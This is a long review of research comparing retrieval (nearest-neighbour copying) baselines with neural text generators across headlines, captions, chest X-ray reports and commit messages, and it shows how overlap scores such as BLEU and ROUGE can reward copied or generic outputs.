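Some of the remaining loss came from the search program. In *Retrieve, Rerank and Rewrite*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2018) built a system that retrieves an old headline and has a network rewrite it for the new story. They also scored the retrieved headlines without rewriting them, using 3.8 million stored pairs and 1,951 Gigaword test sentences.

| Output | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 |
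|---|---|---|
| Random stored headline | 2.81 | 0.00 |
| First search result | 24.44 | 9.63 |
| Best of 30 results, chosen by a trained ranker | 28.77 | 12.49 |
| Best of 30 results, chosen by looking at the reference | 38.90 | 19.22 |
| Best in the store, chosen by looking at the reference | 52.91 | 31.92 |
| Tuned network from 2015 | 29.78 | 11.89 |
| Standard sequence-to-sequence network | 35.01 | 16.55 |
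| Retrieved headline rewritten by a network | 37.04 | 19.03 |

The first search result in Cao and colleagues' evaluation scored 24.44, while the 2015 BM25 baseline scored 16.91. The untuned 2015 network scored similarly in the two evaluations, 29.55 and 30.88, so the scoring method probably explains little of the difference. Cao and colleagues used Lucene, a standard search library, with its English settings, which ignore common words and strip word endings. If those settings are responsible, ordinary choices in the search software improved retrieval by more than half of the 2015 network's 14-point lead over it.

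The ranker was a network trained to predict each candidate's ROUGE score from the new sentence and the old headline. With this ranker, copying came within about a point of the tuned 2015 network on ROUGE-1 and beat it on ROUGE-2. But by then, a standard sequence-to-sequence network scored six points higher.

The two rows that use the reference to choose a headline aren't usable systems, but they show where the retrieval system loses points. It loses ten because the ranker doesn't always pick the best of the 30 search results. A better headline was usually among them, and a perfect ranker would have beaten every neural system in the comparison on ROUGE-1. It loses another 14 because the search misses better headlines whose articles share too few words with the new sentence. No choice of stored headline could recover the last 47 points, since even the best of the 3.8 million only partly matches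 the typical reference.

Wang, Quan and Wang (2019), in *BiSET*, repeated the test with shortlists of different lengths. The first search result scored 23.46, the best of five scored 32.69, the best of ten scored 35.90 and the best of 30 scored 40.49. Longer lists added almost nothing. Some of this rise is luck, because a longer list is more likely to include a headline that shares several words with the reference by chance. With millions of candidates the effect could be large, so 52.91 probably overstates how many useful headlines the store contains.

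When Cao and colleagues' network rewrote the first search result, its output scored 36.01, nearly 12 points more than copying that headline unchanged. When it rewrote the best headline in the store, the score fell from 52.91 to 46.21. Given a random headline, the network scored 32.60, which is worse than the standard network scored with no retrieved headline.

### A high score for the wrong event

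Suppose the reference headline is "earthquake kills 40 in northern peru", and the store holds an old headline, "earthquake kills 12 in northern iran". The old headline shares four of its six words with the reference, so copying it gives a ROUGE-1 score of 67. A generator that writes "dozens dead after powerful quake hits peru" describes the right event but shares only the word "peru", so it scores 15.

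Reports of similar events use similar words, and an overlap score gives the few words that identify the event no more weight than the rest. Data preparation can make this worse. Rush and colleagues replaced every digit in the Gigaword text with the symbol #, which turns both death tolls into "##". The Iranian headline then matches five of six words and scores 83.

Real cases are similar. Cao and colleagues print a test sentence saying that India's children are increasingly overweight and that the government is asking schools to ban junk food. The reference is "indian government asks schools to ban junk food". The retrieved headline, "skorean schools to ban soda junk food", is about the wrong country but has a ROUGE-1 of 67. The standard network wrote "india 's children getting fatter", which is true but scores 0. For the starting order of an Indonesian motorcycle race, the search returned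 "grid positions for british grand prix", which also scores 67.

These examples illustrate the rewriting system and aren't a random sample. In a more systematic count over the outputs, copied headlines contained an average of 0.51 names that appeared in neither the input sentence nor the reference, against 0.34 for the standard network and 0.30 for the rewriting system. The network's figure is not negligible, and generators can also get an event wrong while using the right names. When the White House warned Iran of new sanctions, the 2015 network produced "iran warns of possible new sanctions on nuclear work". That headline reverses who warned whom, yet it shares five of its nine words with the true one.

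Overlap scores are therefore inflated for any headline of the right type, which a nearest neighbour usually is. The baseline lost on headlines even though these scores do little to penalise its main fault, which makes the loss more believable, whereas a win on the same scores would need much more checking.

### Stock sentences and specific questions

The fault is most obvious when every input has a different subject. In *Learning to Generate Wikipedia Summaries for Underserved Languages from Wikidata*, Kaffee, Elsahar and colleagues (2018) trained a network to write the opening sentence of a Wikipedia article in Arabic or Esperanto from a set of facts in Wikidata, a database of statements such as "Floridia, country, Italy". Their retrieval baseline copies the opening sentence for an item with similar facts, so the copied sentence normally describes something else.

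The baseline still scored well, with a standard BLEU (BLEU-4) of 25.98 in Arabic and 24.30 in Esperanto, against 39.20 and 34.85 for the network. Wikipedia's opening sentences follow patterns, which explains much of this. The Esperanto sentence for Floridia, a town in Sicily, is "Floridia estas komunumo de Italio" ("Floridia is a municipality of Italy"). Copying that sentence for the nearby town of Modica would score 67 BLEU if the reference differed only in the name.

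A second version stored sentences with slots in place of rare names and filled the slots from the new item's facts. It isn't strictly a retrieval baseline, because it edits what it copies. The slots raised BLEU-4 to 32.51 in Arabic and 32.41 in Esperanto. On Esperanto BLEU-1, which counts only single words, slot-filling scored 51.66, compared with 49.40 for the network and 49.81 for a version of the network that could fill slots itself. The networks scored higher on every other measure. The Esperanto collection had 126,714 sentences, about half as many as the Arabic one, which may be why the scores were closer there. Kaffee and colleagues also left out the one or two percent of items for which their network failed to finish a sentence, which slightly favors the network.

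Copying did much worse at writing questions. In *Learning to Ask*, Du, Shao and Cardie (2017) trained a network on 70,484 pairs of a Wikipedia sentence and a reading-comprehension question about it. Both of their copying baselines used output matching. One ranked the stored questions by BM25 and the other by edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into another.

| System | BLEU-1 | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L |
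|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, BM25 | 5.18 | 0.12 | 9.16 |
| Retrieval, edit distance | 18.28 | 1.06 | 20.77 |
| Longest clause of the input | 31.71 | 11.20 | 22.47 |
| Best neural network | 43.09 | 12.28 | 39.75 |

Du and colleagues divided the data by article, so no stored question came from the same article as a test sentence. Questions like "When was the party founded?" may be common, but a stored one need not be about the right party. The large gap between the two retrieval methods may come from length. BM25's discount for long texts could have favoured very short questions, which BLEU penalises, while edit distance favours questions nearly as long as the input sentence. Neither result shows how well matching the input to stored sentences would have worked, though the data allowed it because each stored question was paired with its source sentence.

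BLEU-4 also gives the longest clause of the input almost as high a score as the best network's question, although the clause usually isn't a question. ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words in common, separates the two clearly.

### Television recaps

Copying did best on much longer texts. *SummScreen* (Chen, Chu and colleagues, 2021) pairs transcripts of television episodes with human-written recaps. Its retrieval baseline, which matches transcripts by BM25, was included to measure how similar the training and test episodes were, but it turned out to be competitive.

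One of their two collections, ForeverDreaming, covers 88 shows of many genres, with 3,673 episodes for training and recaps of about 114 words. The other, TVMegaSite, covers ten soap operas, with 18,915 training episodes and recaps of about 381 words. In the table, "overlap" is the average of BLEU and three ROUGE scores. "Characters" is the average of four measures of whether a recap names the same characters as the reference and mentions the same pairs together.

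| System | ForeverDreaming: overlap | ForeverDreaming: characters | TVMegaSite: overlap | TVMegaSite: characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recap of the nearest transcript | 18.6 | 43.3 | 24.9 | 49.9 |
| Neural network | 14.1 | 32.8 | 26.1 | 51.5 |
| Hybrid | 13.7 | 41.5 | 22.8 | 55.5 |
| Hybrid, lines chosen using the reference | 14.4 | 48.5 | 25.9 | 61.7 |
| Transcript lines closest to the reference | 19.7 | 52.0 | 26.7 | 60.0 |
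| Stored recap closest to the reference | 23.5 | 38.4 | 28.9 | 44.4 |

The neural network takes the whole transcript as input. The hybrid picks out important lines and passes them to BART, a network pretrained on a large amount of general text. The last three rows are oracles, which use the reference, and the last two choose by ROUGE.

On ForeverDreaming, the copied recap beat the neural network on all eight underlying measures. But the network was weak, and a sample recap it generated for the crime series *Bones* included the sentence "The victim was not have been retrieve her father". On the soap operas, which had five times as many training episodes, the network scored slightly higher than copying on both averages.

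The store also had an advantage over the headline stores because all ten soap operas appear in both the training and the test data, some with thousands of episodes. The nearest transcript could easily be another episode of the same show, and its recap would name many of the right people but describe what they did on a different day. Long texts also share many ordinary words whatever their subject, which raises ROUGE-1. The copied soap recaps scored 43.2 on ROUGE-1 but only 8.6 on ROUGE-2, which counts matches of two words in a row.

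Copying led the hybrid by five points on overlap, but it gave a worse account of what happened when Chen and colleagues themselves rated recaps from ForeverDreaming on a scale from 1 to 5. Copied recaps averaged 1.6 for how well the actions matched those in the reference, regardless of who performed them, while the hybrid averaged 2.3 and the oracle hybrid 2.4. If each system received about 40 of the 120 ratings, the gap of 0.7 between copying and the hybrid is too large to put down to chance. Copying and the hybrid scored about the same, 2.1 and 2.0, on whether the recap related the right characters to one another.

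The human raters did not judge the plain neural network, the system that copying had beaten by the widest margin on ForeverDreaming. Human readers might also have found its recaps worse than the copied ones, but the study didn't test this.

### Beside large language models

The neural systems in these comparisons are now very old. On long narratives, *End-to-End Long Document Summarization using Gradient Caching* (2025) compared GPT-4o, working from instructions alone, with a version of BART trained on the task and able to read whole documents. On film scripts, GPT-4o had the best ROUGE-L, 38.94, but BART did better on ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2. A model trained on reference summaries learns their length and phrasing, which raises its overlap scores. A summary copied from the training set has the same advantage, so these scores could overstate how well a retrieval baseline performs against a large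 language model.

Few summarisation studies from 2025 and 2026 seem to compare copying with neural generators. The earlier *ACI-BENCH* (2023), a collection of doctor-patient conversations with clinical notes, compares ChatGPT and GPT-4 with copying the note from the most similar stored visit. It measures similarity by either shared medical concepts or text embeddings. Only 67 visits are stored, and the copied note is always about another patient.

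More recent papers tend to use other baselines or none. *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries* (2025) includes TextRank, which copies the two most important sentences from the article itself. *Large Language Model-Based Generation of Discharge Summaries* (2025) reports scores only for language models, with ROUGE-1 from 13.99 to 30.90. Hospital summaries share a lot of stock phrasing, so scoring summaries copied from the nearest training example would show how much of the 30.90 could come from that phrasing. This baseline would be just as useful for pathology reports like those that Lee, Oh and colleagues (2026) rewrote to a single template in *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models for Automated Pathology Diagnosis and Report Generation*.

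*Attention Flows* (2026) comes closer to a copying baseline. It scores nine language models' summaries of 150 novels and sets a floor by comparing every possible pair of human summaries. The floor is a BLEU of 1.23, while the models score 3.60 to 4.34 under four different prompts. Copying the summary of a random novel would score roughly the same as the floor, and copying the nearest neighbour's summary would probably score somewhat higher.

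Copying from neighbours is easier to find in classification, where a label doesn't have to state the facts of one input. *Beyond the Vote* (2026) compares four language models with a nearest-neighbour predictor that uses the same eight examples. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (2026) asks how much a language model adds when its prompt already contains retrieved, labelled examples. With the Mistral model, predicting directly from the neighbours' labels recovered 74 to 75 percent of the full prompt's gain over a prompt that only defined the labels on one collection, and 88 to 93 percent on another. The full prompt beat the neighbours in five of six comparisons, by 0.015 to 0.056 on an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1. The language models helped most when the neighbours disagreed, while copying did at least as well when the neighbours were unanimous.

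## Captions and X-ray reports: overlap scores against human judges

A caption for an everyday photograph rarely needs a name or a number. "A man riding a wave on a surfboard" fits thousands of pictures, so copying should work much better for captions than for headlines. Two 2015 studies, mostly by researchers at Microsoft, tested this on MS COCO, a collection of photographs with five human-written captions each. They retrieved from a store of 82,783 images and 413,915 captions. The neural captioners of that year were far weaker than current models that take images as input, but the studies remain useful because they evaluated the same systems with both automatic scores and human judges.

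### Choosing a caption by consensus

Devlin, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Language Models for Image Captioning*, first tested copying a caption from a single neighbour. An image-recognition network turned each photograph into a list of 4,096 numbers. For a new photograph, the program found the training image whose list had the highest cosine similarity to the new one and returned one of that image's five captions at random. On 20,244 test images, this method got a BLEU score of 11.2, compared with 25.7 for a recurrent network that wrote captions from the same lists.

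They then changed only the choice of caption. The new program fetches the k = 90 most similar images, pools their 450 captions, and returns the one that agrees best with the rest of the pool. If C is the pool and M is any set of m captions from it, the consensus caption is

c* = argmax(c in C) max(M ⊂ C, |M| = m) Σ(c′ in M) Sim(c, c′)

Sim measures how many words and short phrases two captions share. Because of the inner maximum, each candidate's total includes only its similarities to the m captions most like it, with m = 125, which excludes outliers.

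To see why that helps, suppose the new photograph shows a surfer and the neighbours supply only four captions. Let the similarity of two captions be twice the number of words they share, divided by the total number of words in both.

| Candidate caption | Total over all three others | Total over the closest two |
|---|---|---|
| a man riding a wave | 1.91 | 1.51 |
| a man riding a big wave | 1.82 | 1.45 |
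| a man on a beach | 1.95 | 1.40 |
| a dog on a beach | 1.56 | 1.20 |

If every caption counts, "a man on a beach" is chosen because it has something in common with the captions about the surfers and about the dog. If only the two closest captions count, "a man riding a wave" is chosen.

The consensus method scored 26.0, more than double the single-neighbour result and slightly above the recurrent network. Some of this gain arises because voting favours typical outputs, which can score higher than a second person's, and has little to do with finding better neighbours.

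Devlin, Gupta and colleagues (2015) varied the parts of the method in *Exploring Nearest Neighbor Approaches for Image Captioning*. Using fewer than 20 neighbours gave clearly worse scores, and beyond 60 the number hardly mattered. Counting every caption in the pool also lowered the score. The image representation mattered far more than either setting. With GIST, an older summary of contours and textures, consensus captions scored 9.0, worse than a random caption from one well-chosen neighbour. A network trained to recognise objects raised the score to 22.3, and further training to predict common caption words raised it to 26.0.

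### What the scores and the judges preferred

Devlin, Gupta and colleagues also submitted consensus captions to the public MS COCO evaluation server, this time using CIDEr to measure similarity between captions. The table gives scores against five references per image.

| Captions | BLEU | CIDEr | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best neural generator | 29.1 | 0.912 | 24.7 |
| Consensus of neighbours | 27.9 | 0.886 | 23.7 |
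| Human | 21.7 | 0.854 | 25.2 |

The consensus method ranked second of eight automatic systems on BLEU and CIDEr and third on METEOR. With 40 references per image, it was again second on BLEU and CIDEr but fifth on METEOR. Human captions had a lower BLEU than all eight systems when there were five references, and they ranked first only on METEOR.

In theory, a caption copied from a close enough image would score about as well as one written by a second person, or roughly 21.7. Copying from the single nearest neighbour scored 11.2. The two scores come from different test images, so the comparison is loose, but the ten-point gap suggests that the nearest photograph often showed something else.

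Human judges saw an image with a system's caption and a person's, and said which was better or that they were equal. Devlin, Cheng and colleagues collected five judgements for each of 1,000 images and took the majority. The "two-stage generator" in the table first predicts which words belong in the caption, then writes many candidate sentences around them, and finally uses a matching network to pick one that suits the image. The combined system adds the recurrent network's scores to that last step.

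| System | BLEU | Judged equal to or better than a human caption | Captions already in training data | BLEU, least familiar fifth of images | BLEU, most familiar fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus of neighbours | 26.0 | 27.6% | 100% | 18.4 | 33.2 |
| Recurrent network | 25.7 | 29.0% | 60.3% | 18.8 | 32.0 |
| Two-stage generator | 25.7 | 34.0% | 30.0% | 20.9 | 29.9 |
| Combined system | 27.3 | 34.2% | 61.3% | 21.7 | 32.0 |

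The first three systems are within 0.3 BLEU of one another, yet the judges clearly preferred the two-stage generator. With 1,000 images, its lead of 6.4 points over copying is about three times the standard error. The recurrent network's lead of 1.4 points could easily be due to chance. BLEU also matched the judges poorly on the combined system, which scored 1.6 BLEU higher than the two-stage generator but only 0.2 points higher with the judges.

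Devlin, Gupta and colleagues suspect that people marked the copied captions down for being too generic. Calling a car red makes a caption better if the car is red and much worse if it is blue, so a caption chosen to agree with dozens of neighbours tends to leave the colour out. Selecting by CIDEr, which rewards rarer phrases, gave more detail, changing one caption from "A cat sitting in a bathroom sink" to "A black and white cat sitting in a bathroom sink". But the judges liked the CIDEr captions no better, rating 26.5 percent of them equal to or better than a human's. Some of the added details may have been wrong, since they came from other photographs.

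Devlin, Cheng and colleagues attribute the recurrent network's weaker results partly to a lack of novelty. The last row of the table counts against this, because the combined system repeated training captions as often as the recurrent network did, yet judges rated it as highly as the two-stage generator. The two systems judges rated highest both use the matching network to check finished sentences against the image, which neither the recurrent network nor the consensus method does. This difference seems a likelier explanation than novelty, though nobody tested it separately.

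### Familiar and unfamiliar photographs

Devlin, Cheng and colleagues measured how familiar a test image was by averaging its similarity to the 50 closest training images. As the distance argument predicts, copying beat the two-stage generator on the most familiar fifth, by 33.2 BLEU to 29.9, but lost on the least familiar fifth, by 18.4 to 20.9. The near-tie on the whole test set therefore depends on how many test photographs have close matches in the training set. Many do in MS COCO. Its makers chose each image to fit one of 80 object categories, so any test photograph of a surfer or a pizza has many counterparts in training.

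The recurrent network's results on the two groups look much more like the copier's than the two-stage generator's. Of its captions, 60.3 percent appeared word for word in the training data, compared with 4.8 percent of human captions. Its captions were also slightly less varied than the copier's, with 33.1 percent unique, compared with 36.6 percent for the copier and 99.4 percent for people. Devlin, Gupta and colleagues cite an earlier captioning network that reproduced training captions up to 80 percent of the time.

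A network can produce a caption that appears in its training data without having memorised it, since short captions such as "a close up of a plate of food" are easy to generate independently. But the retrieval baseline showed that a network could reach a near-record BLEU on this test with hardly any ability to describe a new scene. Devlin, Gupta and colleagues proposed testing on more unusual images, or collecting test images with different search queries from those used for the training set. They also suggested a hybrid that copies captions for familiar photographs and generates new ones for the rest.

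### Chest X-ray reports

Radiology reports look even better suited to copying, because radiologists reuse stock phrases and most patients have a few findings from a limited list. *Chest X-ray Report Generation through Fine-Grained Label Learning* (2020) describes more than 232,000 reports that contain only 924 distinct combinations of findings when tagged with 457 detailed labels. A large store of reports should therefore contain a suitable one for almost any patient. That report is hard to find, though, because the program has to work from the image, and two X-rays can look nearly identical when only one shows a serious disease.

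Overlap scores are especially poor at measuring that difference, so researchers also use clinical scores. One common method uses CheXbert, a program that labels a report for 14 categories such as fluid around the lungs or "no finding". It labels both the output and the reference, and the labels are then compared. Another, RadGraph F1, compares the anatomical terms, observations and relations in the two reports.

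*Baselines for Chest X-Ray Report Generation* (Boag, Hsu and colleagues, 2020) compared overlap scores with clinical accuracy for a random training report, the nearest neighbour's report, text generated from n-gram (word-sequence) statistics, and neural networks. Random but grammatical clinical sentences scored higher on BLEU and CIDEr than the n-gram text, although the n-gram text was more clinically accurate. The more sophisticated models did best on both kinds of measure. *Inspecting state of the art performance and NLP metrics* (Pino, 2020) found that simple and naive methods came close to the best published systems on most of the traditional text scores.

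Later retrieval systems improved the matching. *Retrieval-Based Chest X-Ray Report Generation* (Endo, Krishnan and colleagues, 2021) introduced CXR-RePaiR, which uses output matching to return the stored report whose vector is closest to the new X-ray's. On CheXpert, an outside collection of X-rays, it matched or beat earlier systems on clinical scores, with an average F1 of 0.352. F1 combines the share of reported conditions that are correct with the share of true conditions that the report includes. After the researchers compressed the store, CXR-RePaiR produced reports 70 percent faster than the best generator.

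*Multimodal Image-Text Matching Improves Retrieval-based Chest X-Ray Report Generation* (Jeong, Tian and colleagues, 2023) adds a second step in which a trained network processes the image and each shortlisted report together. The system, X-REM, then joins up to two stored reports, so it does slightly more than a retrieval baseline. Jeong, Tian and colleagues tested it on MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of hospital X-rays. In the table, "impression" is the radiologist's short conclusion and "findings" is the longer description.

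| Section | System | Method | BLEU-2 | CheXbert similarity | RadGraph F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impression | X-REM | Retrieval | 0.084 | 0.384 | 0.133 |
| Impression | CXR-RePaiR | Retrieval | 0.055 | 0.379 | 0.090 |
| Impression | BLIP | Neural generator | 0.030 | 0.309 | 0.046 |
| Findings | X-REM | Retrieval | 0.186 | 0.381 | 0.181 |
| Findings | CvT2DistilGPT2 | Neural generator | 0.196 | 0.375 | 0.183 |
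| Findings | M² Trans | Neural generator | 0.220 | 0.452 | 0.244 |

Retrieval beat the neural generator on impressions, but that generator was a general captioning network with no special training objective for medical text. On findings, retrieval roughly tied with one specialised generator and lost to another that was trained on extra images. *X-TRA* (2023) reports a similar result on the same collection, with retrieved reports scoring higher than most dedicated generators on METEOR and ROUGE.

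Jeong and colleagues also ran X-REM with a limit of one report, so that it only copied a single report. BLEU-2 on impressions fell from 0.084 to 0.072, but CheXbert similarity rose from 0.384 to 0.420. A second report probably adds both words that match the reference and mentions of diseases the patient doesn't have.

Four radiologists then rated impressions from X-REM, CXR-RePaiR and human authors without knowing the source. They found no errors in 18 percent of X-REM's reports, 9 percent of CXR-RePaiR's and 34 percent of the human ones. They found at least one urgent or more serious error in 52 percent of X-REM's reports, 55 percent of CXR-RePaiR's and 36 percent of the human ones. The human figure reflects disagreement among radiologists as much as mistakes. The study had only 240 ratings, none for a neural generator, so it can't show whether radiologists would prefer copied reports to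 generated ones.

### Why a normal report can be dangerous

Most sentences in a typical report say that something is normal. Suppose a patient has a small pneumothorax, which is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, and the reference says:

"The heart is normal in size. The lungs are clear. There is a small left pneumothorax. There is no pleural effusion."

The baseline returns a healthy patient's report:

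"The heart is normal in size. The lungs are clear. There is no pneumothorax. There is no pleural effusion."

The copied report contains 18 of the reference's 21 words, for a ROUGE-1 of 86. A generator that wrote "small left apical pneumothorax, otherwise unremarkable" would score 14, despite correctly reporting the pneumothorax. The copied report wrongly states that there is no pneumothorax, the one finding that could change the patient's treatment. A pneumothorax can enlarge and become life-threatening, but a hurried reader has no cue to doubt the report because it is in a radiologist's own fluent prose.

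Copying a retrieved report can also attribute a disease to a healthy patient. *When Retrieval Hurts* (2026) used a medical image-and-text model to find the three nearest reports for each of 100 X-rays. Of the 28 X-rays with no labelled disease, 24 had at least one abnormal report among the three. If the three neighbours vary independently, about half of the individual reports retrieved for these X-rays were abnormal. The study also gave the retrieved reports to a language model, and the unwanted diseases led to invented findings in its output.

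Copied reports can also mislead when they compare a scan with the patient's previous one, as in "the effusion has improved", because the comparison refers to a different patient's scans. *LaB-RAG* (2024) describes CXR-ReDonE, a successor to CXR-RePaiR that removes references to earlier scans from the stored reports before retrieval.

### Current report generators beside a copied normal report

*RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed recent comparison, uses an even simpler baseline that gives every patient the same normal report. For X-rays, this template is the most frequent normal findings section in the training data, with one sentence trimmed for MIMIC-CXR. For CT scans, it is either a copy of a common normal report or a report assembled from common normal sentences. The paper compares the template with 10 X-ray generators and 13 CT generators.

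Their evaluation uses a language model to split each report into findings, match them with the reference's, and count the clinically significant errors. Radiologists checked a sample and confirmed 93.6 percent of the errors it counted, but thought a quarter of those it called significant were less serious. The table shows the average number of significant errors per report for some of the systems, along with their ROUGE-L scores out of 100. "Missed" covers true findings the report omits or contradicts, and "unsupported" covers claims the reference doesn't support.

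| Collection | Report | Missed | Unsupported | Total errors | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR (X-ray) | CheXagent-2 3B | 1.45 | 0.63 | 2.08 | 27.7 |
| MIMIC-CXR (X-ray) | Normal template | 2.48 | 0.05 | 2.53 | 20.8 |
| MIMIC-CXR (X-ray) | Blank page | 2.86 | 0 | 2.86 | 0 |
| MIMIC-CXR (X-ray) | MedGemma 27B | 2.09 | 1.22 | 3.31 | 13.4 |
| CT-RATE (chest CT) | NV-Reason-CT | 1.29 | 0.38 | 1.67 | 25.0 |
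| CT-RATE (chest CT) | Blank page | 2.09 | 0 | 2.09 | 0 |
| CT-RATE (chest CT) | Normal template | 1.85 | 0.26 | 2.11 | 44.8 |
| CT-RATE (chest CT) | HoloCT-4B | 1.59 | 0.60 | 2.19 | 42.1 |

On CT-RATE, the template ranked first on ROUGE-L, BERTScore and RadGraph F1, although it was no more accurate than a blank report and RadGraph F1 was designed to measure clinical content. Scores based on disease labels ranked it last. NV-Reason-CT made the fewest errors, but its ROUGE-L was barely more than half the template's.

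Three of the ten specialised X-ray models made significantly fewer errors than the template on MIMIC-CXR, and the best of them recovered about half of the significant findings, against 13 percent for the template. CT models did much worse. Across four collections, Corbière and colleagues found CT models significantly worse than the template in 38 of 41 comparisons. Some of the models' errors came from patterns learnt in training. Merlin, for example, reported a hysterectomy in 86 percent of the abdominal scans whose reference report described a prostate.

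These totals count a missed finding and an unsupported one as equally bad, which favours a template that contains almost no findings. When Corbière and colleagues counted each unsupported finding as a quarter of an error, 13 of the 41 CT results beat the template, up from two. A hospital more worried about missed cancers than false alarms might reasonably use a similar weight. A template is fairly safe when the radiologist knows it is one, since they will read the scan and edit the text, but it is dangerous when presented as the output of a system that has supposedly examined the patient.

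*Generating Reports or Repeating Templates?* (Maye-Lasserre, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that several CT models kept producing a small set of near-identical reports. The model with the highest ROUGE-L, 0.388, had the lowest F1 for disease detection, 0.097, and missed all of the rarest quarter of conditions. The paper's own system predicts the diseases from the scan, retrieves five reports that fit the prediction, and has a language model write a new report. Its ROUGE-L was only 0.298, but its F1 was 0.486 and it detected 63 percent of the rarest conditions.

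*Radiological Report Generation as Grounded Set Prediction* (2026) compares ten current generators with three baselines that ignore the image: a constant normal report, the most common training report and a random one. Neither this study nor *RadMatch* includes a baseline that copies the report of the most similar scan. Such a baseline would be easy to add and would show how much of a generator's advantage comes from recognising the general type of X-ray. *An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features* (2024) used one that represents each X-ray as 768 numbers with an existing image network, finds the closest training image and returns its findings section.

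## Commit messages: a published neural result re-examined

Research on commit messages shows what can happen when someone adds the missing nearest-neighbour baseline after a neural result has appeared.

Most software teams keep their code in a version control system such as Git, which records each change as a commit. Git can show the change as a diff, which marks added lines with a plus sign and deleted lines with a minus sign and includes a few unchanged lines around them. The programmer attaches a short commit message, such as "Add missing null check", to explain what changed and ideally why. By one count, about 14 percent of the messages in more than 23,000 Java projects were empty, so a program that could write the message from the diff would be useful.

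### A network that translates diffs

Jiang, Armaly and McMillan (2017), in *Automatically Generating Commit Messages from Diffs using Neural Machine Translation*, treated the task as translation from diffs into English. They started with two million commits from the 1,000 most popular Java projects on GitHub and kept the first sentence of each message. Removing diffs longer than 100 words and symbols left 75,000 commits. Keeping only messages that began with a verb and its object, as in "delete a method", left 32,000, from which they randomly chose 26,000 for training and 3,000 for testing.

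Their network was a sequence-to-sequence model with attention, a mechanism that lets the decoder weigh different parts of the input as it picks each word. Training took 38 hours on a graphics processor (GPU). The network scored 31.92 BLEU, compared with 3.63 for the only outside baseline, a phrase-based translation system. That baseline was weak, since it produced nearly six times as many words as the references.

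The network scored 43.33 on diffs of more than 75 words and symbols but no higher than 12.67 on shorter ones, which is odd because long inputs are usually harder to translate. Its precision also fell unusually little, from 38.1 percent for single words to 29.7 percent for runs of four, which suggests that a message matched the reference either almost entirely or hardly at all. Human ratings also clustered at the extremes. Twenty people, most of them professional programmers, compared 983 generated messages with the developers' own on a scale from 0 to 7. They gave 248 messages a 0 and 234 a 7, and gave no other score more than 100 times.

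Jiang and colleagues suggested that the network handled long diffs better because the training set contained more of them. They also built a filter to catch the bad messages but didn't investigate what the good ones had in common.

### The 71 good messages

In *Neural-machine-translation-based commit message generation*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2018) re-examined the published outputs. Two raters scored 200 random test messages on the same scale and settled their disagreements by discussion. They counted the 71 messages that scored 6 or 7 as good. The researchers then searched the training set using keywords from each good message, and for 70 of the 71 they found a nearly identical message attached to a similar diff.

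In one test commit, a programmer added the line "import h2o_hosts" to a Python file and described the change as "missing import". The network produced "Add h2o_hosts". A training commit had added the same import to another file, with the message "add h2o_hosts".

As with captions, a match like this doesn't prove that the network memorised the message. Liu and colleagues also searched for matches only for the good messages, so the count has no comparison. Most test diffs had a training diff with a cosine similarity above 0.7, so many of the bad outputs probably had a close neighbour too. Still, looking up an old message would have worked in almost every case where the network succeeded.

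Many of the good generated messages also had no value, because for 37 percent of them the developer's own message was what the researchers call noise. Some of this noise came from a bot in the Liferay project that writes "ignore update" followed by a file name. The rest was trivial messages written by people, such as "update changelog" or "bump version" with a number, which repeat what the list of changed files already shows. Simple text patterns identified 16 percent of the test messages as noise, with 12.8 percent from the bot and 3.2 percent trivial.

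When Liu and colleagues removed the noise from the data and retrained the network, its BLEU fell from 31.92 to 14.19. They cautioned that the smaller training set might explain part of the fall. *On the Evaluation of Commit Message Generation Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) later reported results that make this unlikely. The network trained on the uncleaned data scored 97.44 on the noisy test messages alone. On the clean test messages, it scored 19.09 on a smoothed version of BLEU, while the same network trained only on clean data scored 21.60. Removing the noisy training examples therefore helped, and the overall score fell because the test no longer contained messages on which the network scored almost perfectly.

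A separate reproduction had similar results. Van Hal, Post and Wendel (2019), in *Generating Commit Messages from Git Diffs*, slightly beat the original score on the original data, but the score dropped sharply under stricter preprocessing. They concluded that such models do well by memorising certain constructions.

### NNGen

If the good messages were near-copies, a program that copies on purpose ought to do as well. Liu and colleagues built one and called it NNGen, for Nearest Neighbor Generator. It uses input matching and needs no training:

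1. Turn the new diff and every training diff into a bag of words, using plain counts without the idf weighting.
2. Compute the cosine similarity between the new diff and each training diff, and keep the five closest.
3. Compute BLEU between the new diff and each of those five diffs, and pick the highest.
4. Return the message attached to that diff, unchanged.

Step 3 uses BLEU to compare diffs and choose a neighbour, while the evaluation uses it to compare messages. Using BLEU in step 3 recovers some of the word order that a bag of words loses. For example, a diff that replaces "deactivate()" with "close()" has a cosine similarity of 1 with a diff that makes the opposite change, but BLEU distinguishes them. BLEU is slow to compute, so NNGen applies it to only five candidates.

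| Measure | Neural network | NNGen |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU, original data | 31.92 | 38.55 |
| BLEU, cleaned data | 14.19 | 16.42 |
| Training time, original data | 38 hours on a GPU | none |
| Training time, cleaned data | 24 hours on a GPU | none |
| Time to produce the test messages | 4.5 to 17 minutes on a GPU | 23 to 30 seconds on an ordinary processor |
| Mean human rating, 0 to 4, cleaned data | 1.34 | 1.46 |
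| Rated high quality (3 or 4) | 27.4% | 27.8% |
| Rated medium quality (2) | 8.8% | 14.3% |
| Rated low quality (0 or 1) | 63.8% | 57.9% |

NNGen scored 21 percent higher than the network on the original data and 16 percent higher on the cleaned data. Cleaning lowered NNGen's score by 57 percent and the network's by about the same share, so the noise had inflated both scores.

Six doctoral students with experience in Java each read 100 commits from the cleaned test set and scored both systems' messages for similarity to the developer's own, without knowing which system had produced which. Three students rated each of the 200 commits. NNGen's lead of 0.12 points was statistically significant (p = 0.01), though if the test treated all 600 pairs of scores as independent, that p-value is somewhat too low. Nearly all of the lead came from messages of medium quality. The two systems produced equal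 shares of good messages, and more than half of each system's messages were poor.

The comparison shows that on this dataset, a day or more of GPU training gave no advantage over searching old commits. It doesn't show that copying is a good way to write commit messages. It also covers only one early network, trained on 26,000 examples, while translation systems of the time often had millions.

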